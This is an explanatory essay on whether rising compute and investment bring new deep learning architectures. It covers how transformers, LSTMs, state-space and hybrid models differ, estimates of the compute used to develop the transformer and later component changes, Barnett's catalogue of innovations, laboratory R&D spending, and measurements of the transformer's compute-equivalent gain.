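# Do compute and investment bring new deep learning architectures?

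## What is an architecture, and what counts as a new one?

Deep learning builds computer programs from examples rather than hand-written rules. Engineers set up a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure tunes those numbers until the network does its task well. A network's architecture is the fixed plan of which operations it applies to its input, in what order and with what connections. A team at Google published one architecture, the transformer, in 2017, and it has dominated language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) for most of the time since. The computing power and money that companies put into such models have grown enormously since then, and researchers have proposed many other designs. People who look at this history can disagree about whether the spending brings new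 architectures sooner, or better ones, simply because they count different things.

### Network, recipe and data

The adjustable numbers in a network are its parameters. A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. During training, a program feeds the network real text, checks the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, and nudges each parameter in the direction that would have raised that probability. The usual score is the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the true next token, averaged over a lot of text. Lower is better, since the loss on a token is 0.69 if the network gave it a probability of one half and 2.30 if it gave it one tenth.

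The loss a model reaches depends on its architecture, its training recipe and its data. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, describes the layers and their connections separately from the training: 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences, the optimiser Adam (a rule for adjusting the model's weights to reduce its errors), and a step size that rises for 4,000 steps and then shrinks. A transformer trained with another optimiser, or on web pages, is still a transformer. Making a model larger doesn't make its architecture new either. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, treats it as mostly a larger version of the company's earlier Kimi Linear, which had 48 billion parameters.

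Published results often separate the effect of architecture from that of other changes much less cleanly. Moonshot claims that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, the company credits this to the combination of two architectural changes, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training and data recipes. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from the architecture. A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, argues that better data may explain most of the efficiency gains that people usually attribute to algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use "algorithm" to cover architecture, optimiser, step-size schedule and the balance between model size and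 data, so a figure for algorithmic progress doesn't measure architectural progress alone.

### How information travels along a sequence

The main architectures differ in how they carry information from one position in a text to another. For example, to choose between "is" and "are" after "the keys on the table", a model has to use "keys" rather than the nearer noun, "table".

Before 2017 the leading design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a kind of recurrent network. It reads one token at a time and keeps a memory, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. At each step it combines the new token with its output from the previous step. Learned gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1, then control how much of the old memory it keeps, how much new content it adds and how much of the result it outputs. By the end of "the keys on the table", whatever remains of "keys" in the memory has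 been through three more updates. The network also has to finish each token before starting the next, so the hardware can't process all the positions of a text in parallel.

A transformer does without the running memory and uses attention:

1. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original base model). The network adds a signal for the token's position, since nothing else in the design records word order.
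2. The network multiplies each vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value.
3. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions by taking dot products. A function named softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one.
4. The output for that position is the average of the values under those weights. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and the next layer repeats the whole procedure.

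In symbols, attention is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the stacked queries, keys and values and $d_k$ is the length of a key. When the model predicts text, a mask hides the later positions. "Table" can now draw on "keys" in a single step, and in training the hardware can process all positions at once. But attention compares every position with every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. When the model writes, it also stores the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, and *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains that this store grows by one entry with every token.

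A mixture of experts changes the feed-forward part and leaves attention unchanged. Each layer holds many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a learned router sends each token through only a few of them. The model can therefore have many parameters but use only a small fraction of them for each token. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 125 billion parameters and activates 6 billion per token, according to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026).

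State-space models return to a memory of fixed size. At each token, the network shrinks the old memory by some factors and adds a term that depends on the new token. Unlike an LSTM's update, this one is linear in the old memory, so engineers can compute it for a whole training text in parallel. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) groups Mamba, the best-known state-space model, with other designs whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, or nearly so. Like LSTMs, state-space models can't hold a long text word for word, because their memory is a fixed-length list of numbers.

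### Compute, scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that there is no standard way to measure it, and that people disagree about whether to count the shorter rounds of training that follow the main one. For transformers, a common approximation is six operations per parameter per training token, so training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Development compute is a separate quantity, the number of operations used in the experiments to find and test an idea.

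If researchers train the same architecture at many sizes, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve. A scaling law is an equation for that curve, often of the form

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is training compute, $E$ is a floor that no amount of compute gets under (text is never fully predictable), and $A$ and $\alpha$ are numbers fitted to the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found an $\alpha$ of 0.093 for a modern transformer at small scale. At that rate, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor.

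With such curves for an old and a new method, we can measure the difference between them in compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, named this measure the compute-equivalent gain. They devised it for improvements made after training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. The gain is C′/C, where C is the compute used with the new method and C′ is the compute the old method would need to perform equally well. If the old method needs 6 units of compute to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 2, the gain is 3.

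The gain of 3 need not hold at every loss. Suppose that at a lower loss the old method needs 60 units and the new one needs 10. The gain is now 6, so the improvement is scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute rather than a single number. Most of the individual changes they tested had gains below 2, with little sign of growth. The switch from LSTM to transformer was the only architectural change whose gain they found to rise with scale.

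The measure is useful, but it counts operations and nothing else, which leaves out several things that decide whether anybody adopts a design.

A compute-equivalent gain for training leaves out some benefits of an architecture, most obviously lower memory use and faster output. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) relays a figure of 1.84 milliseconds per output token for Kimi Linear at a context of one million tokens, against 11.48 for a comparison design with attention throughout. It also reports that linear attention reduces stored keys and values by 75 to 90 per cent. These figures are second-hand. Davidson and colleagues recognised the omission and listed running costs in a separate column, where some of the improvements they studied made a model up to 200 times as expensive to use.

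A new design may also be valuable because it makes training more stable, even if it saves no operations, since a large run can fail when the loss suddenly shoots up. The Qwen Team trained its new and previous designs at four times the best step size, and the loss spiked frequently with the previous design but not with the new one. The team also found that removing the position signal from the full-attention layers made little difference to the loss during the main training, but after the later stages the model failed to stop writing much more often.

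Comparing architectures by FLOP also leaves out whether a training run is feasible. A trillion operations count the same whether they run in sequence or in parallel, though the time they take is very different. An LSTM must process tokens one at a time, which is a serious handicap on hardware that gets its speed from parallel work. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their own measure. It doesn't capture the benefits of splitting a model across many chips, which makes very large runs more feasible, or of Flash Attention, which computes attention using less time and energy without changing the number of operations.

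### Grades of novelty and ways of counting

New designs differ widely in how much they change. A component change alters one part and leaves the main way of mixing information in place. Examples include newer activation functions, newer position signals and the mixture of experts. A hybrid keeps full attention in some layers and uses recurrent, state-space or linear-attention layers for the rest. A replacement is a new architecture that displaces the dominant one in leading models, as the transformer displaced the LSTM. Because this depends partly on adoption, no design is a replacement when it is first published.

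The grade does not measure how valuable a change is. Mixture of experts is only a component change on this scale, yet Qwen and Moonshot both use it in their largest models.

How often new architectures appear also depends on whether one counts the designs that researchers propose, the designs that leading models adopt, or the designs that replace the standard one. The essayist Gwern keeps a bibliography of dozens of attempts to get around the compute and memory requirements of full attention. As of mid-2023, he judged that none of them had superseded the standard transformer outside a few niches. That period therefore produced many new architectures if one counts proposals, but almost none if one counts replacements. The number of adopted designs falls in between, but it mostly reflects open models because the companies with the strongest closed models publish little about how they build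 them.

### Where the definitions strain

By late 2026, it is hard to say whether some of the largest open models are still transformers, because only about a quarter of their layers use full attention. Qwen3.5 repeats a pattern of three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, and one layer of full attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the 397-billion-parameter version has 15 full-attention layers out of 60. Kimi K3 has 24 out of 93.

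The full-attention quarter helps with retrieval. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that linear attention alone is worse at retrieving details from a text and that hybrids make up the loss. The other three quarters help too. The Qwen Team trained three 25-billion-parameter models on the same amount of text and averaged their scores on nine benchmarks. The model with full attention throughout scored 49.9, and the one-in-four hybrid with Gated DeltaNet scored 53.8. A third model, in which three layers of four could use only the nearest 128 tokens, scored 51.2. This is one company's test of its own design, and the team cautions that it doesn't show which part caused the improvement.

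A rule by majority looks like a way out. One prediction market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, uses such a rule, and it counts linear attention as attention but recurrence as something else. The trouble is that linear attention is also a recurrence. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, showed this with a short piece of algebra. Attention weighs each earlier value $v_j$ by the similarity of a query $q_i$ and a key $k_j$. Write that similarity as a product $\phi(q_i)^{\top}\phi(k_j)$, where $\phi$ is some fixed function, and the query comes out of the sum:

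$$\sum_{j\le i}\phi(q_i)^{\top}\phi(k_j)\,v_j^{\top} = \phi(q_i)^{\top} S_i, \qquad S_i = S_{i-1} + \phi(k_i)\,v_i^{\top}$$

The network is recurrent because it updates the matrix $S_i$, a memory of fixed size, once per token. (A second running sum keeps the weights adding up to one.) Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the old memory by a learned factor between 0 and 1 at every step, much like an LSTM's forget gate. The Qwen Team calls these layers recurrent, but it is also correct to call them attention. Qwen3.5 therefore has attention in either 15 or all 60 of its layers, depending on the description used, and the majority rule gives a different result in each case.

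Katharopoulos and colleagues add that in theory their rewriting covers even ordinary softmax attention. But for softmax the function $\phi$ has infinitely many dimensions, so the fixed-size memory would be infinite, and in practice the model has to keep all the keys and values. Counting this as recurrence would make every transformer that predicts text a recurrent network, and the word would be useless. This suggests classifying a layer by whether its memory grows with the text or stays the same size, rather than by its name. On that test Gated DeltaNet, whose memory stays the same size, belongs with the LSTM and Mamba, and Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 are hybrids with a majority of recurrent layers.

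The test also handles Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, which replaces K3's 24 full-attention layers with sparse ones. In these, each query attends to at most 2,048 earlier positions, chosen by a learned indexer. Raschka notes that earlier tokens stay available for selection at the next step, so the store still grows with the text, and it is more sensible to call this a component change inside a hybrid, even though the model literally has no full attention left. No test of this kind covers every case. In Hymba, which *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes, attention and state-space parts run side by side within the same layer, so counting layers gives no answer.

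The answer to the main question depends on whether one counts proposals, adoptions or replacements. Researchers proposed many new architectures as spending rose. One can also count the adoption of hybrids as change, though it came slowly. Whether anything has replaced the transformer depends on how one classifies Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. If any remaining attention makes a model a transformer, nothing has replaced the transformer since 2017. But if the majority of its layers determines what a model is, and a fixed-size memory counts as recurrence, a replacement is already under way in some leading open models.

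## How much compute did it take to develop the transformer and later changes?

The transformer is the last architecture that clearly replaced its predecessor, however one classifies the hybrids of 2026. The compute used to develop it is therefore the best available estimate of what a replacement needs. The amount was small enough that one modern GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in deep learning) could redo the original paper's experiments in a little over a day. Some later changes to the architecture used thousands of times more compute, although each altered much less.

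### From an add-on to the whole network

Attention is older than the transformer. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added it to a recurrent network for machine translation, so that the network could use information from any word of the source sentence while producing the translation, instead of relying only on its memory of the sentence. By 2017, according to Vaswani and colleagues, attention was an integral part of strong translation models but was still nearly always combined with a recurrent network. One of the few exceptions was a 2016 model by Ankur Parikh, Oscar Täckström, Dipanjan Das and Jakob Uszkoreit. Uszkoreit then proposed replacing recurrence with attention altogether.

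The transformer was designed mainly for speed. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time. Engineers can partly compensate by training on many sentences at once, but memory limits how many fit, especially when the sentences are long. Other groups had tried convolutional networks, which combine each word with its near neighbours and can process all positions in parallel, but these had trouble connecting distant words. The number of operations needed to connect two words grows in proportion to the distance between them in ConvS2S and with the logarithm of the distance in ByteNet, while in a transformer it stays constant.

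The available chips also influenced smaller design choices. Researchers commonly scored a query against a key with either a small neural network or a dot product. In theory the two methods need about the same amount of computation, but dot products run much faster in practice because programmers had already heavily optimised matrix multiplication, so the team used them. With long vectors, the dot products can get so large that the softmax's gradients become tiny, so the team divided them by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to keep them in a workable range.

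Six of the paper's eight authors gave Google as their affiliation, and the other two, Aidan Gomez of the University of Toronto and Illia Polosukhin, did the work while at Google. A footnote lists who did what. Ashish Vaswani and Polosukhin designed and built the first models. Noam Shazeer proposed the scaled dot product, the position signal and the use of several attention "heads" in parallel. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones tried out variants, and Łukasz Kaiser and Gomez spent "countless long days" on the software library the team used for its experiments. The design also included residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output), layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range) and byte-pair encoding (which splits rare words into pieces), all of which came from work done one or two years earlier.

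### A little over a day on one H100

The team trained all its models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The base model took 100,000 steps and 12 hours, and the big model took 300,000 steps and 3.5 days. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) adds up the compute used to train every model in the transformer paper, including the variants, and gets 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether governments could slow the improvement of AI methods by restricting compute.

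Barnett's total looks too low at first. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that training a big model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they trained two, one for German and one for French, which comes to 4.6 × 10¹⁹. They also trained the base model for both languages and 18 variants of it, at roughly 3.3 × 10¹⁸ each. Together, all these models took about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly three times Barnett's figure.

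Barnett's number probably differs from the paper's because he counted operations differently. The paper's estimate multiplies training time by the number of GPUs and by 9.5 trillion operations per second, which is about 90 per cent of a P100's maximum speed. Real training rarely gets close to that. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. At each step, about 25,000 tokens pass through the half of the network that reads the source sentence, and about 25,000 through the half that writes the translation. Applying the rule to all the models in the paper gives about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, almost exactly Barnett's number. So he seems to have counted the operations that the models required, while the paper's figures are closer to what the GPUs could have done in the time.

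To get a feeling for 4 × 10¹⁹, we can convert it into time on an H100, the Nvidia chip behind many models of 2023 to 2025. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the peak speed as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 40 per cent of that peak,

$$\frac{4\times10^{19}}{0.4\times 9.89\times10^{14}} \approx 101{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 28\ \text{hours}.$$

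The larger total would take 79 hours. The assumed 40 per cent is slightly optimistic, since Denain and Wu use 15 to 35 per cent for the companies they study. At 15 per cent, the 28 hours would become 75. These differences make little difference to the conclusion. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, 28 hours would cost $42 to $84.

The transformer took little compute to develop, even by the standards of 2017. "Attention Is All You Need" estimates that a ConvS2S ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged, used 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP for English to French alone. By the same method of counting, that ensemble used about eleven times as much compute as everything in the transformer paper combined. The gap was wider for the largest systems. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that ordinary training runs began to need large dedicated clusters around 2018, when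 they exceeded roughly 10²² FLOP, or 250 times Barnett's total. Two Go-playing systems of that period, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, used so much more compute than the rest that Epoch AI left them out of its preferred trend. Most of their compute went into simulated games.

The gap to recent models is far larger. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3 and 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about 100,000 times and 1.1 million times the transformer's 28 hours. DeepSeek used the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends gives a range of 86 million to 396 million GPU-hours.

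### Two GPUs, eight GPUs, 64 GPUs

Ilya Sutskever made a well-known version of this comparison in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, and now runs the research company SSI. He argued that good research needs some compute but not the largest amount anyone has. He said AlexNet took two GPUs and the transformer took 8 to 64, with no single experiment in the transformer paper using more than 64. He guessed that 64 GPUs from 2017 would equal about two of today's.

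The papers mostly support Sutskever's account. Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on two gaming GPUs for five to six days. Sutskever was wrong to call this "the total amount of compute used for it", because the AlexNet paper also reports results from averaging several such networks, each trained separately. For the transformer, Vaswani and colleagues report using eight GPUs for all their models. Sutskever's figure of 64 doesn't appear in their paper. It may refer to the team's unpublished experiments, but Sutskever did not co-write the paper and gave no source for the figure.

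His conversion to modern GPUs is somewhat cautious. By Barnett's figures, the eight P100s that the team reported have a combined peak of 84.8 trillion operations per second, less than a tenth of an H100's. Sixty-four P100s would have about 680 trillion, which is still less than a single H100. These comparisons use less precise arithmetic for the H100 than for the P100, which overstates the H100's advantage.

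However, the number of GPUs measures hardware capacity, not how long the hardware ran or how many times the team started again. Eight GPUs can do about a hundred times as much computation in a year as in 3.5 days.

### What the 28 hours leave out

Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the paper, and the team certainly ran others. According to the footnote on credit, Parmar "designed, implemented, tuned and evaluated countless model variants", but the paper reports 18. Nobody has published the number of abandoned runs. If there were ten for every reported one, the total would be only about 12 days on one H100, and with a hundred it would be four months. Barnett describes his totals as a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, but not on the compute required, since a team with less hardware could have skipped some experiments or made them smaller.

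The total also excludes the compute used for earlier research. The transformer would not have existed in 2017 without Bahdanau's attention, residual connections or several years of work on recurrent translation. How much of that compute to count towards the transformer is a matter of convention, because the same research also benefited every rival architecture.

Staff cost more than chips. Any of the eight authors probably earned more in a day than the $42 to $84 that the reported experiments would cost now. They also had plenty of hardware at Google, and colleagues who had built some of the best translation systems of the time. Google's wealth may well have helped to produce the transformer more through hiring and freedom to explore than through the size of any experiment. We can't test this with the compute figure because it excludes salaries.

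The largest omission is the work that came afterwards. The 2017 paper covered translation and English grammar, with models of up to 213 million parameters. It gave no direct evidence that the design would suit a general-purpose language model a thousand times larger. Other researchers first had to learn how to train it well. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018) used about four years of GPU time on English-to-Czech translation, mainly to work out settings such as batch size, the number of sentences processed at once. That is about ten times the roughly 136 days of GPU time for the runs reported in the original paper, although the GPUs were different. One finding was that larger batches improved the translations as well as speeding up training.

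Large language models came next. Google's BERT (2018) showed that a transformer trained on ordinary text could be adapted to many language tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) showed how capable a model could become just by learning to predict text. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 7,500 times Barnett's total for the transformer. In the interview with Sutskever, Patel objected that the transformer became famous only because people validated it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed.

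Only part of the compute used to train GPT-3 should count toward developing the transformer, because OpenAI wanted the model for its own sake and would have trained some large model anyway. But someone had to do training runs like that before everyone else could be confident in the design. Inventing the transformer took about a day of compute on an H100, plus an unknown number of failed attempts. Establishing it as the standard took at least thousands of times more compute, most of which OpenAI used.

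### Thirty-six innovations in two models

One case can't show whether developing new architectures takes more compute than it used to. Of the work covered here, only Barnett's catalogue tries to measure this across many changes. He began with Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose makers had described their training in detail, and the earlier models they were based on. He then listed 36 innovations in pretraining (the long main phase of training on text) that these models used, including some that had only inspired a modification. For each innovation, he found the paper that introduced it and added up the compute used to train all the models in that paper. He also recorded the total speed of the hardware. Where a paper was unclear, he sometimes wrote to its authors.

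Eight of the 36 are changes of architecture. The rest concern data, more efficient arithmetic, optimisers, scaling laws and ways to spread training over many chips. The eight are below in date order, each with Barnett's FLOP figure, that figure as a multiple of the transformer's total, and the time that much compute would take on H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Change | Year | FLOP | Multiple of the transformer | H100-hours |
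|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.00 × 10¹⁹ | 1 | 28 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.37 × 10²⁰ | 3.4 | 96 |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.56 × 10²⁰ | 14 | 390 |
| Rotary position embedding | 2021 | 9.62 × 10¹⁹ | 2.4 | 68 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.91 × 10²¹ | 48 | 1,300 |
| Higher base frequency for rotary embedding | 2023 | 1.01 × 10²² | 250 | 7,100 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | 1.19 × 10²³ | 3,000 | 84,000 |
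| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.56 × 10²³ | 3,900 | 110,000 |

All the entries after the transformer are component changes. RMSNorm is a simpler layer normalisation, and SwiGLU adds a learned gate to the feed-forward layers. Rotary position embedding encodes word order by rotating the queries and keys, and the later adjustment to its base frequency helps with longer texts. Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache the model keeps while it generates text by letting several heads share the same keys and values, and multi-head latent attention shrinks it by compressing the keys and values. DeepSeekMoE is DeepSeek's version of the mixture of experts.

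Compute rises by a factor of 3,900 from the first row to the last, in just under seven years, or by a factor of about 3.3 a year. That rate depends heavily on the last two rows, which both come from DeepSeek; with only eight points, one company's habits can shift the trend considerably. Up to the sixth row, in September 2023, compute rises by a factor of 2.4 a year.

Across the whole catalogue, Barnett finds that the FLOP per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38) and hardware capacity by a factor of 2.14 (1.44 to 2.76). The FLOP trend excludes nine innovations whose experiments used a negligible number of operations. Most of these are methods for dividing work among chips. They don't change the model's mathematics, so engineers can check them without training a whole model, but the checks require a lot of hardware for a short time. For one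 such method, PTD-P, the engineers used hardware equivalent to nearly 500 H100s.

### Rising need or rising supply?

The trend could mean that good ideas have become harder to find and test, in which case more spending is necessary just to keep new architectures coming at the old rate. It could also mean only that researchers had more compute and used it. If so, a small group could still develop the next transformer on a few GPUs.

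Barnett's data can't settle the question, but he reports that the FLOP that researchers used for an innovation correlates with the hardware they had, as one would expect if they simply used what was available. Cheaper chips explain only part of the growth. FLOP per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year and performance per dollar by about 1.3, so spending per innovation roughly doubled annually.

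The table contains some further evidence for supply. The transformer is the biggest change on the list and has the smallest compute figure. The higher base frequency amounts to choosing a different constant in the position signal, yet its compute figure is 250 times the transformer's. It is hard to believe that the idea required this much. The researchers, who worked at Meta, wanted long-context models and tested the change on models of the kind they meant to use. Innovations that took little compute also kept appearing. In August 2024 DeepSeek introduced a new way to balance the load among experts, with experiments that used 2.76 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a fortieth of what it had used for DeepSeekMoE that January.

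There is also a decent argument that later changes to the transformer needed a lot of compute to develop. An experiment has to be large enough to distinguish a gain from noise, which is harder when the gain is small. Gundlach and colleagues found that most individual changes to the transformer reduced compute by less than a factor of two. The transformer itself beat the best earlier translation systems by a margin clear enough to see on eight GPUs, but showing that a change improves a well-tuned transformer by a few per cent may take many long runs. Engineers at a company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a model will also want to see a change work at close to full size before they use it.

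If this is right, though, the need for compute rises mainly for component changes. A design with a large advantage might still be detectable in a small experiment, provided the advantage exists at small scale. So the 3,900-fold rise is poor evidence that the next replacement will require 3,900 times the compute of the last one. The rise reflects how much compute well-equipped companies chose to use to refine the transformer.

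Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train the largest models grew by 4 to 5 times a year up to May 2024, faster than the compute per innovation in Barnett's data, so the typical experiments got smaller relative to the models they were meant for. The experiments for multi-head latent attention used about 0.3 per cent of the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Google's Gemini Ultra, released a few months earlier. At the prices used above, they would cost roughly $160,000 to $330,000, which is more than many university groups can afford but trivial for a large AI company.

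To properly distinguish the compute researchers needed from the compute they had, one would have to repeat some of the compute-intensive developments with far less and see whether the researchers still reached the right conclusion. Barnett also suggests interviewing researchers about how much compute went into failed and unpublished work. He expects that if compute became scarce, researchers would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and perhaps look for a different sort of innovation.

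### What a cap would have allowed

Barnett counts how many of the 36 innovations would still have been possible under a limit on compute. About half would have been possible if training compute were capped at the amount used for GPT-2, or if hardware were capped at the equivalent of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on AI chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

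Barnett's result looks somewhat weaker when his list is checked entry by entry. Common estimates for GPT-2 are between 1 × 10²¹ and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and 18 to 21 of the 36 innovations used less than that. But nine of these used negligible FLOP, and most of those nine needed a great deal of hardware. If the caps on FLOP and hardware applied together, only 10 to 14 innovations would remain. The list also has no hardware figure for 13 of the 36, including most of the innovations with the highest FLOP, so the claim about eight H100s seems to rest on the other 23.

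The transformer, RMSNorm, SwiGLU and rotary position embedding all fit under both caps, and grouped-query attention is borderline. The transformer, the only replacement in the catalogue, could have been developed under limits far stricter than any government has proposed for AI research.

A cap may also do less harm than the count implies, because researchers could use less compute or run their hardware for longer. But the count excludes failed experiments and later validation. Researchers permanently capped at GPT-2's level of compute could have invented the transformer but could never have trained GPT-3, and might not have learned how valuable the transformer was. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive complained of a lack of advanced chips rather than money. He was presumably thinking of his whole business, not only research, but his remark is a reason to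 be cautious about Barnett's conclusion on export controls.

Barnett also extends his trends to 2028, when the median innovation (excluding those with negligible FLOP) would involve 10²⁴ FLOP and the median hardware would equal about 1,000 H100s. Caps at these levels might then slow progress. If the supply of compute drives the trend, the projection describes what researchers will probably use in 2028, which could be much more than they need.

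The catalogue also omits unpublished work from closed companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have the most compute, and everything that happens after pretraining. Developers tend to cite their own work, and 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek. Because he started from two transformers, he could only find changes that fit into a transformer. The catalogue therefore excludes Mamba and other alternatives to the transformer, and can't show how much compute it takes to develop one.

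### What laboratories spend on experiments

Published papers show only part of the compute that goes into research, while company accounts cover all of it but in far less detail. In the best-studied case, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, not counting the cost of serving customers. The estimate is based on figures that OpenAI had shown to investors, which date from September 2024 and include a forecast for the last quarter.

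Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released or announced, took only 9.6 per cent of the $5 billion. They found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million in R&D compute spending and 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million. The margins of error are wide. One MiniMax video model accounts for about 40 per cent of that company's total for final runs, and Denain and Wu could only guess its training cost to within a factor of ten.

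The other 77 to 90 per cent includes synthetic training data and models that the companies never released, as well as experiments in the ordinary sense. These percentages are shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the FLOP, because GPUs stand idle more often during research, while people wait for results or fix bugs. Patel said in the interview with Sutskever that companies like OpenAI spend $5 to $6 billion a year on experiments. That is a bit too high for 2024, when OpenAI spent about that much on all its R&D compute, including the final runs.

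Spending on compute has since grown. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers that year, after devoting a larger share to R&D in 2024. By the end of 2025, the company had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s. At 40 per cent of peak performance, that many H100s could do the transformer paper's computation in about 0.06 seconds.

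The newest figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026 ahead of a sale of shares in the United States. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this, or 66 per cent, went to training, research and internal use of Claude models, compared with at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025. Anthropic doesn't disclose the split between training and research, so nobody can calculate a figure comparable to OpenAI's 9.6 per cent.

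None of these companies reports what it spends on looking for new architectures. The share could be tiny, since the same budgets also cover data, optimisers, reinforcement learning and safety tests. But if OpenAI had devoted 1 per cent of its 2024 R&D compute spending, excluding final training runs, to architecture, that would have been about $45 million, enough to repeat the reported experiments behind the transformer more than 500,000 times at present prices.

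## How large was the transformer's gain, and did it grow with compute?

The transformer took little compute to develop, but its benefit is much harder to measure. Estimates of its compute-equivalent gain over earlier networks run from about 7 times to more than 1,000 times. They differ partly because some researchers compared published models from different years, while others trained old and new designs side by side. But the gain itself may also have grown, from moderate for the models of 2017 to huge for the larger ones companies trained later. In that case, rising spending made an existing architecture more valuable, which is easy to mistake for spending producing new architectures.

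### An estimate from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate of how fast training methods improve. They collected test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. For 231 of these models they knew the date, the size and the amount of training text. They then fitted a scaling law in which better methods make each parameter and each token count for more as time passes:

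$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{gt})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{ht})^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, $t$ the time in years, and $g$ and $h$ the yearly rates of improvement. According to the fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Compounded from 2014 to 2023, this comes to a gain of about 22,000-fold. Later authors often give the period as 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues start in 2014, the year of the earliest model whose training compute they knew. They call the extrapolation naive and note that they never directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

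They attribute only a modest part of this to the transformer. Their formula lowers every transformer's predicted loss by the same proportion, which they estimate at 4.6 per cent. Because loss falls so slowly with compute in their model, an older network would need 7.2 times the compute to make up the difference (95 per cent interval 3.3 to 45.7). On this estimate, the transformer's gain equalled nearly two years of ordinary progress.

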